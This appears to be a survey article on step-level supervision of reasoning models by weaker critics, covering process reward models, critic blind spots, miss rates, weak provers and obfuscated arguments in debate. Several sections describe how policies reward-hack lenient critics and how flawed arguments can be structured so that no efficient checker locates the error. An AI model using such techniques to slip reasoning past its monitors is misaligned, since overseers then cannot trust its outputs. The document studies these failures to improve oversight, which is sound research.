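# Step-level supervision when the reasoning policy outperforms its critic

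## How a critic supervises reasoning steps, and what its blind spots are

Step-level supervision, or process supervision, means checking a language model's reasoning one step at a time. One model, the policy, writes a solution to a problem as a series of steps that end in an answer. A second model, the critic, reads the problem and the steps and judges whether each step is correct. Developers use the judgments to pick the best of several solutions, or as a reward when they train the policy further. The main alternative, outcome supervision, is to check only the final answer.

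Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on individual steps and feedback on final answers, using grade-school arithmetic problems. Both led to about the same share of wrong final answers, but sound reasoning required step-level feedback or a learned reward that imitated it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, a dataset called PRM800K. Their step-level critic picked out correct solutions more reliably than a critic trained on final answers.

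Errors that a critic misses remain in the solutions it accepts, and these misses are not random. The policy may also be better than the critic at solving the problems (the capability gap). A weaker critic can still be useful, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. What happens to the missed errors as the policy improves is an open question.

### A solution with one wrong step

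Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's. Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? Lightman and colleagues print an answer from their policy, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Condensed, it runs:

1. Alice can pick any of 5 balls and Bob any of 6, which makes 30 possible outcomes.
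2. The bags match only if the two exchanged balls of the same colour.
3. There are five colours, so five of the outcomes qualify.
4. The probability is 5/30, or 1/6.

Step 3 is wrong. When Bob picks, his bag holds two balls of the colour Alice sent, and he can pick either one. Ten outcomes therefore qualify, and the probability is 1/3. The error is hard to notice because step 4 follows from step 3 and the arithmetic is correct. The critic, also a fine-tuned GPT-4, accepted the step.

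The same critic did catch the error when a policy rewrote 20 × 80 + 8 × 90 + 2 × 100 as 21 × 80 + 8 × 90 + 100. Redoing the sum is enough to find that mistake, but finding the mistake about the balls requires working out what is in Bob's bag. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between policies. Weak policies often write solutions that contradict themselves. Strong ones are more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the omission, and critics tend to accept these solutions.

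A blind spot is a kind of error that a critic rarely or never catches. Blind spots can differ considerably between critics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired solutions with unrelated questions. A critic from the developer Skywork typically lowered its score by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one from Alibaba's Qwen team kept its score high. When the researchers planted false assumptions in the reasoning, the Qwen critic gave some of the corrupted solutions the maximum penalty but barely lowered its score for many others.

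### Critics that score and critics that write

The original form of critic is the process reward model (PRM). Developers build one by adding a small classifier to a language model, which outputs a score at the end of each step, and training it on labelled steps. Lightman and colleagues' critic output the probability that a human labeller would approve the step. Their labellers stopped at the first mistake in a solution, so the critic learned to find that mistake but learned nothing about the steps after it.

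A generative critic writes out a check of the solution before it gives a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these two stages "think" and "judge". Developers can still get a numerical score from the critic by using the probability it assigns to the word "correct". *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows such a check for a solution about a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. The critic recomputes the original surface area as 40. It then checks the claim that the cut leaves the area unchanged by going through the three faces that disappear and the three that appear, and it accepts the step. At the end, it questions whether cuts can change the area after all, then drops the doubt.

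Writing out its checks helps a critic find errors. Khalifa and colleagues tuned their critic on 1,000 written checks containing about 8,000 step labels. It beat scoring critics trained on roughly a hundred times as many labels at finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions with errors marked by people. Models without such tuning did much worse as critics. Some tried to solve the problem from scratch, others looped until they ran out of space, and changing a few words in the instructions could move the score by three or four points.

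Zhou and colleagues observed that generative critics also tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the policy's. In 39% of the cases where critics rejected a correct solution to a set of hard problems, the critic had made a mistake in its own working. So a critic that cannot solve a problem may reject correct solutions to it, in addition to accepting incorrect ones.

### From step scores to one score

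To compare solutions, the scores for each solution's steps must be reduced to a single score. The usual rules take the last step's score, the lowest score, or the product of all the scores. Taking the lowest score rates a solution by its worst step. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score.

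The last-step rule suits scores that forecast whether a solution will succeed. Human labels are expensive, so many developers have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and label the step by how often, or whether, it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a critic trained on these labels forecasts success rather than judging whether a step is correct. Its last forecast already accounts for all the earlier steps, so multiplying the forecasts counts the same evidence several times. In their tests, the last score worked best for forecasting critics, while the product and the minimum worked better for critics trained on human or model judgments of the steps.

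The rules can easily disagree. Suppose one solution has five steps that each score 0.9, and another has two steps that score 0.7 and 0.95. The product favours the shorter solution (0.67 to 0.59), as does the last step's score (0.95 to 0.9), but the minimum favours the longer one (0.9 to 0.7).

The rule for combining step scores hardly affects accuracy on final answers, but it matters more for which reasoning gets through. Lightman and colleagues' critic reached 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last-step and product rules were within one percentage point of each other on average for each policy. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects the product for the number of steps. A Qwen critic chose among 32 solutions to each of 500 problems. The two rules picked different solutions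 for 216 of the problems, but the number of correct answers was 372 under one and 369 under the other, so accuracy on final answers can hide a large change in which arguments a critic endorses.

Some step-level critics have shifted towards judging outcomes. Zhang and colleagues found that four open process reward models (PRMs) gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

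### Selecting solutions and rewarding steps

The simplest use of a critic is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N solutions and the one the critic scores highest becomes the output. Lightman and colleagues used up to 1,860 solutions per problem. In guided search, the critic scores partial solutions, and the policy continues only from the best of them. If the critic misses an early error, that error affects every step that follows.

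In reinforcement learning the critic's scores change the policy itself. Uesato and colleagues had the policy propose 96 versions of each step, kept the one their PRM scored highest, continued from there, and then trained the policy on the finished solutions. Other methods use the score directly as a reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use the known solution to that problem to show why missed errors are dangerous. The best policy under such a penalty writes a step with probability proportional to

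(original probability) × exp(r/β),

where r is the critic's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a right step and a wrong step that the policy was equally likely to write. If the critic gives them 0.7 and 0.9, and β is 0.1, training ends with the wrong step about seven times as likely as the right one. Selection would merely have failed to remove the wrong step. Carried far enough, the process becomes reward hacking, in which the reward climbs while the quality it should measure stalls or falls.

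### Measuring what gets past the critic

For a critic that accepts or rejects solutions or steps, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct ones it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong ones it rejects. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calls these completeness and soundness.

Critics that score steps tend to accept most correct steps but also many wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model (PRM) accepted 95% of correct steps and rejected only 31% of wrong ones. A generative critic, GenPRM-7B, was stricter, accepting 52% of correct steps and rejecting 74% of wrong ones. Training data partly explains such leniency. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps are correct, because even a failed solution usually starts with correct steps. When Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen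 critic on matched pairs of right and wrong steps, it accepted 47% of wrong steps, down from 69%, but rejected 13% of correct steps, up from 4%.

Zhou and colleagues, like many others, count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. A TNR computed this way leaves out solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had people read solutions with correct answers and found that flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems. On ProcessBench cases of this kind, every open PRM they tested, except their own two new ones, found the error less than half the time on average.

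Three further measures bear on the question of a policy that outgrows its critic:

- The miss rate is the share of wrong steps or solutions that the critic accepts, or 1 − TNR.
- The residual error rate is the share of accepted solutions that are wrong.
- The blind-spot share is the share of accepted errors that belong to kinds the critic seldom catches. When it rises, the surviving errors are becoming concentrated in the blind spots.

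The residual error rate depends on the policy as well as the critic. Let p be the policy's accuracy, the share of its solutions that are right. Of everything the policy writes, the critic accepts a share p·TPR that is right and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) that is wrong. Hence

accuracy of accepted solutions = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)),

and the residual error rate is one minus this.

Agrawal and colleagues derive the expression as a ceiling on the accuracy of best-of-N selection with an accept-or-reject critic, as does Iyengar (2026) in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Drawing more samples makes the critic more likely to accept something, but it doesn't change the proportion of accepted solutions that are correct. A critic that rejects many good solutions but never accepts a bad one therefore only makes the search longer, and accuracy still approaches 100% with enough samples. If the critic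 accepts some bad solutions, accuracy stays below 100% however many samples the policy draws.

The formula is exact when it counts solutions in a pool, but a forecast has to apply it problem by problem, because problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which solves problems from one benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems. When a system submits the top-scoring solution, its accuracy depends on how often the critic is right about the solutions it scores highest, which may be more or less often than its average.

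### Two policies, one critic

An invented example shows how the three measures can diverge. A critic accepts every correct solution and catches 90% of obvious errors but only 20% of subtle ones. Two policies each write 100 solutions.

| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 80 |
| Plainly wrong | 50 | 8 |
| Subtly wrong | 10 | 12 |
| Plain errors accepted | 5 | 0.8 |
| Subtle errors accepted | 8 | 9.6 |
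| Miss rate | 13/60 = 22% | 10.4/20 = 52% |
| Blind-spot share | 8/13 = 62% | 9.6/10.4 = 92% |
| Residual error rate | 13/53 = 25% | 10.4/90.4 = 12% |

Whether things get worse with a stronger policy depends on the measure. Someone who acts on a single accepted solution faces half the risk, but anyone relying on the critic to find the policy's mistakes is far worse off, because it now misses most of them.

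Both columns use the same critic, and its TNR drops from 78% to 48% only because the errors it judges are different. TNR is an average over kinds of error, so a TNR measured on one policy's mistakes may not hold for another's.

The residual error rate falls here because the stronger policy writes one-sixth as many wrong solutions for every right one, while the critic's miss rate rises only by a factor of 2.4. Even if the critic accepted everything, the error rate with the stronger policy would be 20%, less than the 25% with the weaker policy and the actual critic. But a more accurate policy can also raise the residual error rate. If a policy got 82 of 100 solutions right and the other 18 all had subtle errors, it would be slightly more accurate than the stronger policy here, but the residual error rate would rise from 12% to 15%.

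The blind-spot share rises for two reasons. First, the policy's strength changes the mix of errors before filtering. Subtle errors made up 17% of the weaker policy's errors and 60% of the stronger one's. Second, the critic accepts 80% of subtle errors but only 10% of plain ones, which multiplies the ratio of subtle to plain errors by eight for either policy. Separating the two effects requires measuring the mix of errors before filtering as well as after.

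Asking the critic several times and taking a majority vote does not remove a blind spot and can make it worse. If the critic in the example judges each solution three times, and its verdicts are independent for a given kind of error, the majority catches 97% of plain errors but only 10% of subtle ones. Voting then lowers the residual error rate from 25% to 21% for the weaker policy but raises it from 11.5% to 12.1% for the stronger one. Iyengar proves that, in general, voting lowers the accuracy ceiling whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong solutions by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real language models acting as critics met this condition on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using different critics may not help much either, since a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 got past at least six of the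 eight models Iyengar examined.

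## When checking is easier than solving

A critic that is worse than the policy at solving problems can still supervise it if checking a solution takes less skill than finding one. Factoring is the standard example. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of a 270-digit number, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude. Hall reports in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that even RSA-250, a number twenty digits shorter, took a team several months and thousands of computers to factor. Yet anyone can confirm Weis's factors with a single multiplication, without knowing how Claude found them.

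Complexity theory generalises the example. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, though Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability at 96%. Supervision needs only the fast check, so it doesn't depend on whether the classes differ. Multiplication would still confirm a number's factors even if factoring turned out to be easy.

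Language models have a similar asymmetry. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can quickly compute the probability it assigns to a given response, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case.

Researchers use the word "gap" for three different things here:

- The difference in cost between checking and solving is a property of the problem.
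- The generator–verifier gap, as researchers measure it, is the accuracy a policy gains when a particular critic selects among its outputs.
- The capability gap is the difference between two models' ability to solve the same problems.

A critic can be much less capable than the policy and still check its answers reliably on some problems. For example, a program that only multiplies is far less capable than Claude, but it never accepts a wrong factorisation. A language model, however, may fail to carry out a check even when the check requires very little computation.

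### Measuring what a critic adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generator–verifier gap formally. Let J(f) be the average quality of what policy f writes. If a right solution counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, this is the policy's accuracy. A critic g scores each solution, and a rule w turns the scores into weights, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. With f[w(g)] for the policy's output after this reweighting,

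gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f).

A policy that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, however good the critic. The relative gap therefore divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement, and averages over problems:

relative gap(f, g) = average of (accuracy after selection − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

We can treat the two invented policies' 100 solutions from the previous section as attempts at one problem. The critic raises the weaker policy from 40% to 75.5%, a gap of 35.5 points and a relative gap of 59%. It raises the stronger one from 80% to 88.5%, a gap of 8.5 points and a relative gap of 42%.

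For a critic that accepts or rejects, the absolute gap follows from the earlier formula for the accuracy of accepted solutions. With p for the policy's accuracy, t for the critic's true positive rate and m for its miss rate,

gap = p(1 − p)(t − m) / (pt + (1 − p)m).

The gap is positive whenever the critic accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. This condition is easy to meet and doesn't depend on the critic's own ability to solve the problem, so a positive gap is weak evidence of good supervision. For example, the stronger policy gains 8.5 points from a critic that misses more than half of the policy's errors.

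The factor 1 − p makes the absolute gap shrink as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, even if the critic still catches the same share of errors. The relative gap corrects for this. If the critic had kept its 22% miss rate on the stronger policy, the relative gap would have risen to 74%. Instead, it fell to 42% because the remaining errors were harder to catch.

Song and colleagues measured these gaps for untuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 solutions per problem. They mostly had each model judge its own work. On grade-school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from this under nearly every method of judging, although they solved some of the problems. For larger models, the method mattered. When a model wrote out its reasons and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining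 compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

In that experiment the critic improved along with the policy. Song and colleagues also paired models of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. For a given policy, a larger critic produced a larger gain. Stronger policies gained less from the same critic, and a small critic checking a larger policy sometimes produced no gain.

They attribute the decline to a stronger model's errors being harder to detect. That is plausible, but they report these pairings as absolute gaps, so some of the decline may come from stronger policies having fewer errors to remove. Miss rates for each policy, which later tests of fixed critics measured, would separate the two explanations. The pairings with no gain at all are harder to explain by fewer errors, since they suggest that the critic barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect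 ones.

### Detecting a flaw without naming it

A critic can also detect that an answer is flawed without being able to identify the flaw. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues looked for this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) by training each model on three tasks: answering a question, judging whether an answer has a flaw, and writing a critique. Most of the questions asked for a summary of some aspect of a text. In one example, the answer wrongly gave a medieval kingdom as the setting of a story about a king, and the critique was that the story is set in a video game.

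They compared the three abilities on a common scale:

- **Generator:** the average quality of the model's answers.
- **Discriminator:** the quality when the model writes two answers and its own flaw score picks the better one.
- **Critique:** the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a human decides which critique is valid and more severe.

If the discriminator beats the critique, the model's scores reflect problems that its critiques leave out. A difference in overall capability can't explain the result, because one model learned all the tasks together.

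The discriminator did better than critiques on summaries and on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver picks true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. The 3-SAT result is surprising because a complete critique only has to name one clause that fails. Critiques did better on six-digit addition and on a set of reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, the discriminator's lead stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, so increasing model size alone did not close the gap between what the models could detect and what they could explain.

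Saunders and colleagues suggest that some of that lead may come from the discriminator recognising the writing style of a labeller whose answers tended to be worse, rather than from hidden knowledge of flaws. However, their method slightly favours critiques, because a model can guess at a flaw and rely on the human to reject bad guesses.

For step-level supervision, this creates a trade-off between the two kinds of critic. A score may use information that a written check doesn't contain. But a person who can't judge a whole solution may be able to judge a named flaw, and can do little with a score alone. Labellers in the same experiments found about 50% more flaws when they saw the model's critiques. Larger models also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, yet their critiques of their own answers improved faster. That is encouraging for a critic that grows with its policy, but it doesn't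 show what happens when the critic falls behind.

### Rewarding progress with a weaker prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, offer the most explicit argument that a weaker model can improve a stronger one. They score a step by whether it makes success more likely, not by whether it is correct. They measure this by having another model, the prover, try to complete the policy's unfinished solution.

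Let s be the solution so far and a the next step. Q<sup>μ</sup>(s, a) is the chance that the prover μ reaches the right answer after that step, and V<sup>μ</sup>(s) is its chance before the step. The progress made by the step, called its advantage in reinforcement learning, is

A<sup>μ</sup>(s, a) = Q<sup>μ</sup>(s, a) − V<sup>μ</sup>(s).

Like developers of other forecasting critics, Setlur and colleagues estimate these chances from sampled completions. They then train a critic to predict the prover's progress. The policy π receives Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) + α·A<sup>μ</sup>(s, a), which is its own chance of success plus a bonus for progress, scaled by α.

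If the prover is the policy itself, the bonus only repeats what the final answers already provide. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step, good or bad, and a very weak one fails after every step, so neither can be used to measure progress. Scoring steps by the prover's chance of success, instead of the change in it, can reward useless steps. Policies that Setlur and colleagues trained this way learned to open every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which scored well because a strong prover could still succeed from there.

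Their theorem concerns one small update to the policy. It assumes exact values for Q<sup>π</sup> and A<sup>μ</sup>, and a policy whose step probabilities can change independently in every situation. With α set to 1, the update multiplies the probability of each step by exp(γ(A<sup>π</sup> + A<sup>μ</sup>)) and rescales, where γ is a small step size. The published bound on the gain in the policy's accuracy is

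gain ≥ c·γ·(Var[A<sup>μ</sup>] + E[A<sup>μ</sup>·A<sup>π</sup>]),

for some positive constant c, with the variance and the average taken over steps the policy would write. The variance is large when the prover distinguishes sharply between steps. The second term is positive when prover and policy tend to benefit from the same steps. The prover's overall accuracy appears nowhere, which is why a weak prover can qualify.

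However, the printed proof reverses a sign partway through, so it does not establish this bound. The update rule itself gives a similar result. The gain is the sum, over steps, of the change in each step's probability times A<sup>π</sup>. For small γ, this contributes

γ·(Var[A<sup>π</sup>] + E[A<sup>π</sup>·A<sup>μ</sup>])

in each situation the policy meets. The first term is what training on final answers would achieve alone, and the second is what the prover adds. A weaker prover can still help a stronger policy, but it has to agree with the policy about which steps are better. Distinguishing sharply between steps is not enough.

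Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two steps. It solves the problem 85% of the time after the good step and 75% after the bad one, so its accuracy is 80% and A<sup>π</sup> is +0.05 for the good step and −0.05 for the bad one. Let γ be 1, which is large but makes little difference with advantages this small, and hold all later steps fixed. Each prover is also equally likely to choose either step.

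| Prover | Its success after the good step / bad step | E[A<sup>π</sup>·A<sup>μ</sup>] | Policy's accuracy after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 80.2% |
| Weak, agrees with the policy | 50% / 10% | +0.01 | 81.2% |
| Nearly perfect | 99% / 99% | 0 | 80.2% |
| Weak, disagrees with the policy | 10% / 50% | −0.01 | 79.3% |

The weak prover that agrees succeeds only 30% of the time overall, yet it makes the update about five times as effective as training on final answers alone. The nearly perfect prover adds nothing. The weak prover that disagrees makes the policy worse, even though the expression in the published bound is positive for it (0.04 − 0.01).

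A weak prover might rate the worse step higher because it can't finish the method that the better step begins, but can finish the cruder method that the worse step leads to. This seems more likely as the capability gap grows, since a stronger policy will have more methods that the prover lacks.

One way to guarantee agreement is to use the policy itself as the prover, giving it K attempts and counting a success if any attempt is right. Its chance of success is then 1 − (1 − Q<sup>π</sup>)<sup>K</sup>, which keeps the policy's ranking of steps. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 5% after another, four attempts raise these rates to 34% and 19%, tripling the difference. For the policy in the table, four attempts raise both rates above 99.5% and shrink the difference from 10 points to 0.3. So a poor policy benefits from a prover stronger than itself, while a good policy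 may need a weaker one.

The experiments partly support this. Setlur and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. In guided search, the 27-billion-parameter policy gained more from the 9-billion-parameter prover than from one of its own size. In reinforcement learning, the smallest prover worked best for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies. The policies outperformed their provers within a few updates, but the fixed critics continued to help. Final accuracy was more than seven points higher than with rewards for final answers alone.

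This is good evidence that a policy can keep learning from a model it has surpassed. But the researchers used an answer key to identify wrong answers, both when they labelled the prover's completions and when they rewarded the policy. The prover only had to help work out which steps deserved credit. The reward also isn't designed to favour sound reasoning. Setlur and colleagues argue that a policy may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps on the way to the right answer, so such a critic could reward a false step that happens to help. Their result therefore doesn't apply directly to problems without known answers, or to uses in which the argument itself has to be right.

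### When a weaker critic is enough

Without an answer key, a weaker critic has to rely on checks it can carry out itself. Values that satisfy a 3-SAT puzzle are easy to confirm, one clause at a time, but nobody knows a short check that works in general for the claim that no such values exist. Steps such as "these are all the cases" often make this second kind of claim. Outside mathematics, the checks can be as hard as the original question. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging the plan raises difficult economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate.

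When no short check is available, a critic may try to solve the problem itself and compare answers, as Zhou and colleagues saw generative critics do. It then no longer benefits from checking being easier than solving, so nothing offsets its weakness relative to the policy.

Even a short check helps only if the critic can perform it. Song and colleagues tested this with four-by-four sudoku, where checking a completed grid means confirming that it keeps the given numbers and that each row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 2% of the puzzles and gained nothing from checking its answers, while the 72-billion-parameter version solved 9% and gained 17 points. Song and colleagues suspect that the models saw plenty of mathematical checking in pretraining but little sudoku checking. A critic's skill therefore seems to depend on practice with that kind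 of check as well as on how simple the check is.

How easily a critic can check a step also depends on how the policy writes it. In the problem about Alice and Bob, a critic has to redo the count to refute the faulty step. If the policy had written that Bob's bag now holds one ball of the colour Alice sent, so there is one way to match for each colour, a much weaker critic could have caught the error by counting the balls in the bag.

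Formal proof is an extreme case of checking being easier than solving. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof by Claude that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P and NP differ. It came with 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a simple program can check every step of a proof. That program could never have found the proof, but this doesn't weaken its check. According to Aaronson, Lean certifies such proofs to a standard well beyond what mathematicians normally expect of a journal paper. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proof, explains that a person still has to compare the formal theorem with the one in the paper, because Lean cannot check that their definitions and assumptions match.

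Breaking an argument into small steps works less well when the critic is a language model, because it makes mistakes on easy checks too. A critic that wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, independently of one another, will accept 82% of correct solutions with 20 steps but only 13% of those with 200. Smaller steps help only if they also make the critic considerably more reliable on each step. The policy also doesn't have to write steps that are easy to check, and it may even produce an obfuscated argument, whose flaw no one can locate efficiently.

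Finally, a step may rest on a fact, such as a published theorem or the boiling point of a compound. A critic that doesn't know the fact can't recover it by reasoning longer about the step. Song and colleagues found that on trivia questions, Qwen-2 models of every size they tested gained less than one percentage point by checking their own answers, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Huang and colleagues make the related point that a model can't create information by training on its own outputs, only make better use of what it already contains.

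A separate critic may know facts that the policy does not, or be able to look them up, and can then correct a policy that is better at solving problems overall. The size of the capability gap is a poor predictor of whether this will happen, because two models with a given difference in accuracy may share nearly all their factual errors or hardly any.

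## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that no efficient critic can locate

An argument can contain an error that nobody can find in a reasonable time, even when everyone involved has good reason to believe it is there. Barnes and Christiano described these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020) after encountering them in tests of debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, two debaters defend different answers to a question, and a judge who couldn't answer it alone decides who wins.

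Debate is often recursive. One debater supports an answer with a few subclaims, the opponent picks the subclaim that looks wrong, and the first debater has to support it in the same way. After enough rounds, they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. The judge follows only one path through the argument, so the full argument can be far too large to read. But the path leads to the flaw only if the opponent can tell, in each round, which subclaim is wrong.

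### How the problem arose

Barnes and Christiano used people in place of models. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who reasoned well but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. New rules stopped several dishonest tactics, such as evading questions or changing the meaning of a word mid-debate. The rules did not stop one tactic, in which a dishonest debater wrote a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, but could only reply that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

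An honest debater may be able to say only that a long argument has a flaw somewhere, without locating it. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge has little basis for deciding who is right. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to favour the right side.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large product of two secret primes. The honest debater argues that the number is composite, using a primality test that can quickly show this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. An opponent who could always pick the false one would find a factor by repeated halving, and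 nobody knows an efficient way to find one. So the honest debater guesses in each round, and the judge ends up with a small range of numbers that almost certainly contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from the honest one. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart, but had not systematically shown them to other experts, so it is unclear how well hidden the flaws were.

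### One false step in a hundred

Step scores have the same problem. If a critic knows that exactly one of an argument's 100 steps is false but has no idea which, it should consider each step 99% likely to be true and score every step at 0.99. It should give the same scores to an argument in which each step has a separate 1% chance of being false, even though that argument might contain no false steps.

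| | Exactly one step is false | Each step has a separate 1% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| Score of every step | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lowest score | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Product of the scores | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| True chance that all steps hold | 0 | 0.37 |

No rule for combining the scores can distinguish the two arguments, because the scores are identical and don't capture how the errors are related. In the first argument, each step that turns out to be true makes the remaining steps more likely to be false.

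Barnes and Christiano met a similar difficulty in debate, and had the debaters give each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims were true. If the critic scored steps this way here, the first would get 99/100, the second 98/99, and so on down to 1/2 for the 99th and 0 for the last. The product is 0, as it should be. But the critic can only give these scores if it already knows that the argument fails and keeps track of this through all 100 steps. The scores are also a poor training signal, since the last step gets the lowest score even though it is 99% likely to be fine.

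A critic that evaluates the whole solution can keep the information that separate step scores lose. It might reject the argument about RSA-2048 because a primality test contradicts the conclusion, but it still couldn't identify which step to fix.

Arguments of this kind are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, Barnes and Christiano suggest picking a statement A that is 50% likely to be true, then claiming both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, and exactly one of the resulting claims will be false. Seven rounds produce 128 claims, each more than 99% likely to be true.

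But a critic that could check each step of a hundred-step argument would soon find the flaw. The argument is obfuscated only if the steps are too hard to check, like claims about a number's factors in a huge range, or if breaking them into checkable pieces produces too many to check. Most written solutions to competition problems probably meet neither condition.

### How this differs from a blind spot

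A blind spot is specific to a particular critic, and a better critic could have caught the faulty count in the problem about Alice and Bob's balls. No efficient critic can locate an obfuscated flaw, including the policy that wrote the argument, so the flaw can survive even when the critic is as capable as the policy.

Whether a critic can find a flaw efficiently depends on what people know how to compute. For example, a false claim that RSA-896 has no factor in some range was hard to refute until Weis factored the number.

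A high miss rate is not evidence of obfuscation, because the critic accepts a wrong step whether the flaw is obfuscated or falls in the critic's blind spot. If a somewhat better critic finds the error, it was a blind spot. If that critic also misses it, the error could still be either kind, because an even better critic might find it.

Blind spots and obfuscated arguments also need different remedies. Retraining a critic on the errors it missed can shrink a blind spot, but retraining it on obfuscated arguments may only teach it to distrust long arguments of a certain form, including sound ones.

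### Could training produce obfuscated arguments?

A policy could write obfuscated arguments without intending to deceive. Barnes and Christiano's general recipe starts from an answer that "may or may not be true". The debater looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues for that subclaim, and repeats the process. The debater never needs to know where the flaw is, or whether there is one.

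Some step-level rewards would favour obfuscated arguments. Suppose a critic gives a doubtful step a score of 0.37. If the policy breaks it into 100 smaller steps that each score 0.99, the product is still about 0.37, but the lowest score has risen to 0.99. A policy trained to raise its lowest score gains by spreading a doubtful inference over many steps, whether or not the inference is sound. Rewarding the product removes this incentive if the critic's scores are accurate, but the incentive returns if the critic rounds 0.99 up to 1.

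This prediction is based only on the incentives. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier experiments, which suggests to them that training is likely to lead to it in some settings. Those experiments were Barnes and Christiano's, in which human debaters defended answers they knew to be false. No experiment so far has shown a trained reasoning model producing obfuscated arguments.

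### Writing out every step

One formal reply, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have the first debater write out every step of the argument. The second debater names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

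Obfuscation fails here because the second debater can go through the finished text and find the mistake. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors, a dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every candidate, which would take far too long.

Human judgement varies, so a second version asks the first debater to predict it. In one example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning, excludes one as flawed, and predicts that 75% of people would agree. If the opponent objects, the judge polls a sample of people and compares the result with the prediction.

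This version works well only if the final answer is not too sensitive to individual judgements. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of judgements the judge needs grows with K². For some arguments K is as large as the number of steps, and the method then saves no work. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million samples of the disputed step, so the theorem describes how the number of judgements grows but doesn't provide a practical procedure.

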